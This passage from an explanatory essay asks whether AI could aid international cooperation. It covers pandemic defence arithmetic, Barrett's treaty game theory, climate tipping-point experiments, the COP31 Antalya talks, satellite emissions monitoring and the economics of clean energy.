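Governments readily agree that terrorists shouldn't start a pandemic. But an attacker could look for the country with the weakest rules, so governments may need to coordinate on prevention, for example by making companies that sell custom DNA check their orders. A group that wants mass death has no interest in a bargain, and even a perfect treaty among states wouldn't bind it. The risk also grows with the number of such groups. If ten groups could make a dangerous germ and each had a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 1%. With a thousand groups, it would be about 63%.

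Much depends on whether AI speeds up defence enough to offset any help it gives attackers. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, the number of cases doubles every four days, and an effective response takes 100 days. If nothing slows the spread before then, there will be 25 doublings, or about 34 million cases. If AI cut the response time to 60 days, there would be 15 doublings, or about 33,000 cases. But if AI also helped an attacker make a germ that doubled every two days, there would be 30 doublings in those 60 days, or about a billion cases, and the world would be in more danger despite the faster response.

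The current Ebola epidemic shows how slow the response can be even to a known type of virus. It began in May 2026, the leading vaccines entered their first human trials that summer, and nearly 3,800 people had died by mid-September. Ebola also spreads less easily than a germ an attacker might choose.

Bernard raises the possibility that attack will gain a large advantage over defence before anyone builds AI that can solve the problem. Extinction could then become very likely, and aligned AI would arrive too late to help. Bernard cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 3% over the next century. That figure is Ord's personal judgement, and Bernard stresses that such estimates are uncertain.

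Defences that work against many germs look more promising than racing to design a new vaccine each time. If cleaner indoor air and better masks lengthened the doubling time in the last example from two days to six, cases would double only ten times in 60 days, to about 1,000. A country could adopt these defences without knowing which germ was coming or waiting for its rivals to sign an agreement.

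## What blocks cooperation on climate change

When a country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions, most of the benefit goes to other countries, because the gas warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. By contrast, a country that cleans its indoor air protects its own people whatever its neighbours do.

Suppose ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3.5, and each cut benefits every country, including the one that makes it, by 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so none does. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of the disease-surveillance stations.

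### Why only four countries sign

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many countries would join a treaty that no outside authority could enforce. In the ten-country example, the payoffs depend on how many take part:

| Countries that cut | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none left) |

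Only a group of four is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the gain of the country that left would fall from 0.5 to 0. In a group of five, a country that left would raise its gain from 1.5 to 4, because the remaining four would continue without it. With four members, the ten countries gain 26 in total, out of a possible 65. Every country would rather be an outsider, so they still have to settle which four will sign.

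The ten couldn't believably threaten to abandon the treaty if one of them left, because the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping. Countries that deal with each other year after year have the same difficulty. In theory, patient countries can sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish any cheat forever, but Barrett objects that they could always meet again and call off a punishment that hurt them all.

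As with the surveillance stations, nothing is hidden, so better information alone would still leave the group at four. Better enforcement wouldn't help either, because countries could still refuse to sign. Barrett gets the same result even after assuming that every country keeps its word. A device that bound each country to cut emissions only if the other nine did would solve the problem, provided nobody could reopen the deal after a country refused.

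The model also implies that treaties attract the most members when the gains from cooperating are smallest. If each cut cost 9.5, all ten countries would sign, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already used two other models to argue that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

Other economists have found ways for larger groups to keep cooperating. *How to Cooperate in the Emissions Game* proposes that a country that falls short one year must make up for it the next, while the others do correspondingly less. The total effort stays the same, so the countries that met their commitments gain by applying the penalty. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the theory, notes that a common version of the model supports groups of at most three countries, but that groups can be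 larger when countries also choose how long a treaty lasts and how much to invest in clean technology.

Almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. According to Barrett, the benefits of banning the most harmful chemicals were so large that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside it, and it restricted trade with non-members. In the ten-country example, a country gains 2.5 by leaving a treaty that all ten have joined, so losing trade worth more than 2.5 would keep it in, as long as the other countries were willing to restrict trade.

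### When better information does help

Information matters more if warming has a tipping point, beyond which the damage suddenly gets much worse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with 400 students in Germany who played a game in groups of ten.

Players bought chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20, depending on the version of the game. The threshold was 150 chips in some versions. In others, a computerised wheel picked it after the players had bought their chips, with any number between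 100 and 200 equally likely.

| What the players knew | Average chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the threshold | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the loss | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. Nobody gains by dropping out, so the players only need to coordinate. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip costs €1 but reduces the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer, plus the usual €0.05 return. Each player therefore does better by buying less, and has a reason to free-ride again. Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. Almost everyone who knew the threshold bought at least as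 many chips as they had pledged, while 82% of those who knew the size of the loss but not the threshold bought fewer.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) explains why a known threshold can keep countries in a treaty. Suppose six countries have €40 each and must contribute €120 in total to avoid a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. If all six sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five can cut their total contribution to €84, because the sixth will do no worse by paying the missing €36 than by risking the disaster. The country that left then ends up with €4 instead of €20. This works only if avoiding the disaster is worth much more than it costs.

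### Could AI locate the tipping point precisely enough?

The uncertainty has to be very small for this to work. In the game, an expensive chip is worth its price only if

15 ÷ w + 0.05 ≥ 1,

where w is the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. The range can therefore be at most about 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance. When it lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups suffered the loss.

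Scientists would probably narrow the uncertainty about the threshold for disaster gradually, after countries had formed habits of not cooperating. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played a ten-round game in which they had to contribute enough money to reach a threshold, somewhere between $0 and $240, to avoid disaster. Halfway through, some groups received a vague warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others a more precise warning that it was between $108 and $132. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 42% with no warning, 38% with the vague warning and 61% with the precise one. The precise warning clearly increased contributions, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement in the chance of success could have been luck.

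A warning may also reveal that more is needed than people expected. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, groups that had expected to need about 100 tokens learned halfway through that they would need between 145 and 155. Only 36% reached 150, not significantly more than the 28% of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150, only 64% reached it.

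AI could improve climate models and detect early signs that an ice sheet or ocean current is becoming unstable. But Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could tip at any carbon dioxide concentration from 350 to 550 parts per million, a range of 22% either side of the middle. In their game, fear of the threshold often got players to cooperate when the range was 3% either side, but not when it was 7%. They also warn that some systems may tip without any detectable signal, and that reliable signals may come too late for countries to act. AI might discover that a feared threshold doesn't exist, which would be good news but would remove a reason to cut emissions.

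These percentages don't apply directly to the real climate, because the precision needed depends on the stakes. If the expensive chips cost €0.15 instead of €1, the range could be 150 chips wide, so even knowing only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 would be precise enough. AI that made emissions cuts cheaper might therefore do more than AI that improved forecasts to help the fear of a tipping point produce cooperation.

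### Who loses at home

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that free-riding isn't the main obstacle to climate cooperation. If it were, the paper says, countries would match each other's efforts and do little without a treaty to stop free-riders. It finds weak evidence of this behavior in statistics, archives and interviews with political elites. One case it examines is the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty. Other countries increased their commitments after the United States withdrew, according to BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*.

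On their account, the main conflict is within countries. Climate policy hurts coal companies and their workers and helps makers of wind turbines, and what a government does depends on which side has more power. Suppose a policy would cost a country's coal regions $4 billion and bring everyone else cleaner air and new industry worth $5 billion. The country would gain even if no other country acted, but the coal regions might still block the policy. Everyone else could offer them $4.5 billion to accept it. But the regions would have to close their mines first and trust future governments to keep paying, much as the ruler in Acemoglu's argument would have to trust the citizens to pay a pension.

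Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, reply that standard models of free-riding don't make the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger test. In the ten-country example without a treaty, each country loses 2.5 by cutting emissions, whatever the others do, so it has no reason to respond when another country changes its policy. Free-riding also doesn't always mean doing nothing, since a large country that got a benefit of 4 from its own cut would make it alone. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, answer that good evidence for free-riding is still missing.

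Some research challenges the prediction that one country's climate efforts lead others to do less. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions, in which only unconditional pledges increased support abroad for stronger climate policy. The political scientist Justin Melnick also challenges the prediction.

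The survey results are a good objection to the idea that voters mainly fear being exploited by foreigners. But domestic politics and free-riding could both block cooperation, since domestic politics may determine which countries act while free-riding keeps their total effort too low. AI could help with the domestic conflict by working out who would lose from a policy and how much compensation they would need. The losers would still need a reason to trust that they would be compensated, and a precise estimate of their losses might help them organise against the policy.

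### The talks in Antalya

The latest UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late. The hosts had proposed an overall agreement, the Antalya pact, but the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The text had no clear commitments on reducing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, the money that helps poorer countries cut emissions and cope with warming.

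Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, give an account more sympathetic to developing countries. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weak terms on finance, but not with this addition. These countries also objected to the EU's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods. Economists might see such a charge as a way to discourage free-riding, but the countries that pay it may see it as shifting costs onto them.

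The conference agreed on 36 agenda items, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports, but many results were modest or procedural. Countries couldn't agree on a programme for cutting emissions or on guidance for their national pledges.

The dispute was largely about who should pay and how quickly countries should give up fossil fuels. Hidden information doesn't explain much of it, since the main demands were public. An AI mediator might have found vaguer wording that everyone could sign, but that wouldn't have settled either question. Some countries made progress by acting in smaller groups. About 80 signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035, and others supported plans for moving away from fossil fuels.

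### Watching emissions and simulating talks

Governments mostly report their own emissions, and AI can help outsiders check those reports. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and charities, uses satellite images and machine learning to estimate the emissions of individual power plants and factories. A plant's carbon dioxide is hard to measure from space because the air already contains so much, so software often infers it from signs such as steam. Methane leaks are easier to detect. Countries also have less reason to fear this monitoring than arms inspections, because a power plant's emissions reveal few military secrets.

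Monitoring can solve a problem when the only obstacle is missing information. For example, a gas company may not know that a pipe is leaking and may save money by fixing it. When there are other obstacles, a warning may not lead to action. In 2024 the UN Environment Programme reported that governments and companies had responded to only about 1% of its satellite alerts about large methane leaks. A year later it reported 12%. Better measurements could also support border charges and penalties for countries that miss their targets, but in the ten-country example, monitoring alone wouldn't persuade a fifth country to join.

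Researchers have also used AI agents to test rules for climate talks. In RICE-N, a simulation released in 2022, each agent runs a region's economy, trades with the others and negotiates over emissions. Researchers can use such simulations to test many possible treaties easily and find loopholes before a government does. But in one of RICE-N's example procedures, the software holds each region to the cuts it has accepted, which assumes away the enforcement problem. The simulation also leaves out elections and pressure from coal regions. The results are therefore better evidence about how rules might work than about whether governments would adopt them.

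### Making clean energy cheap enough

AI could also remove the need for a treaty, as it could with the surveillance stations, if it made clean energy so cheap that a cut in the ten-country example cost less than 1. But a smaller fall in cost could do harm:

| Cost of a cut | Countries that cut | Total gain | Gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
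| 0.9 | 10 | 91 | 91 |

When cuts become cheaper, a smaller group can still gain by continuing to cut after a member leaves, so each member has less reason to stay. This effect lasts until the cost falls below 1. Real countries differ, so some would pass that point well before others, and the change would be more gradual.

Cheap clean energy would greatly reduce the risk from climate change, but it wouldn't make countries better at coordinating. Each would cut emissions to save money, with or without an agreement. If they later needed to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and each unit of removal again cost 3.5 and gave every country a benefit of 1, only four countries would sign a treaty to do it. Cutting emissions this way would therefore be poor evidence that AI could help the same countries avoid a war.

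Developing the technology may still require some cooperation. Suppose research costing 15 would reduce the cost of a cut from 3.5 to 0.9. The net benefit to each of the four treaty members would rise from 0.5 to 9.1. That gain of 8.6 is too small for any of them to fund the research alone, but two could share the cost and both still benefit. Getting two countries to agree is much easier than getting ten to agree. Harstad points out that a country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so others will expect it to accept a tighter limit in the next treaty. Governments may therefore hold back from investing. Once countries have the technology, though, they have less to gain by breaking an agreement.

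The best evidence for this route comes from solar power. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and that most new renewable projects now produce power more cheaply than new fossil-fuel plants would. No treaty forced countries to buy solar panels, although subsidies in several countries helped. But new solar plants also have to compete with existing fossil-fuel plants, and they need storage or backup when the sun isn't shining. As demand for coal and oil falls, their prices may fall too, making these fuels more attractive to countries that still use them. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, owners of coal mines and oil fields may also fight harder as clean energy threatens more of their business.

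AI might speed up progress by finding better battery materials or running power grids more efficiently, but it also uses a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres, which do many things besides AI, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. It expected emissions from this electricity use to rise from about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to between 300 and 500 million by 2035. It also estimated that widespread use of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035.

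On those figures, AI would reduce emissions overall if companies achieved just over a third of the possible savings, even with data centre emissions at the upper estimate. But the IEA warned that such widespread use was not guaranteed, whereas companies are already building the data centres. A breakthrough that made clean power cheaper than running existing coal plants would affect emissions far more than either the savings or the data centres, because it would also reduce the data centres' emissions.
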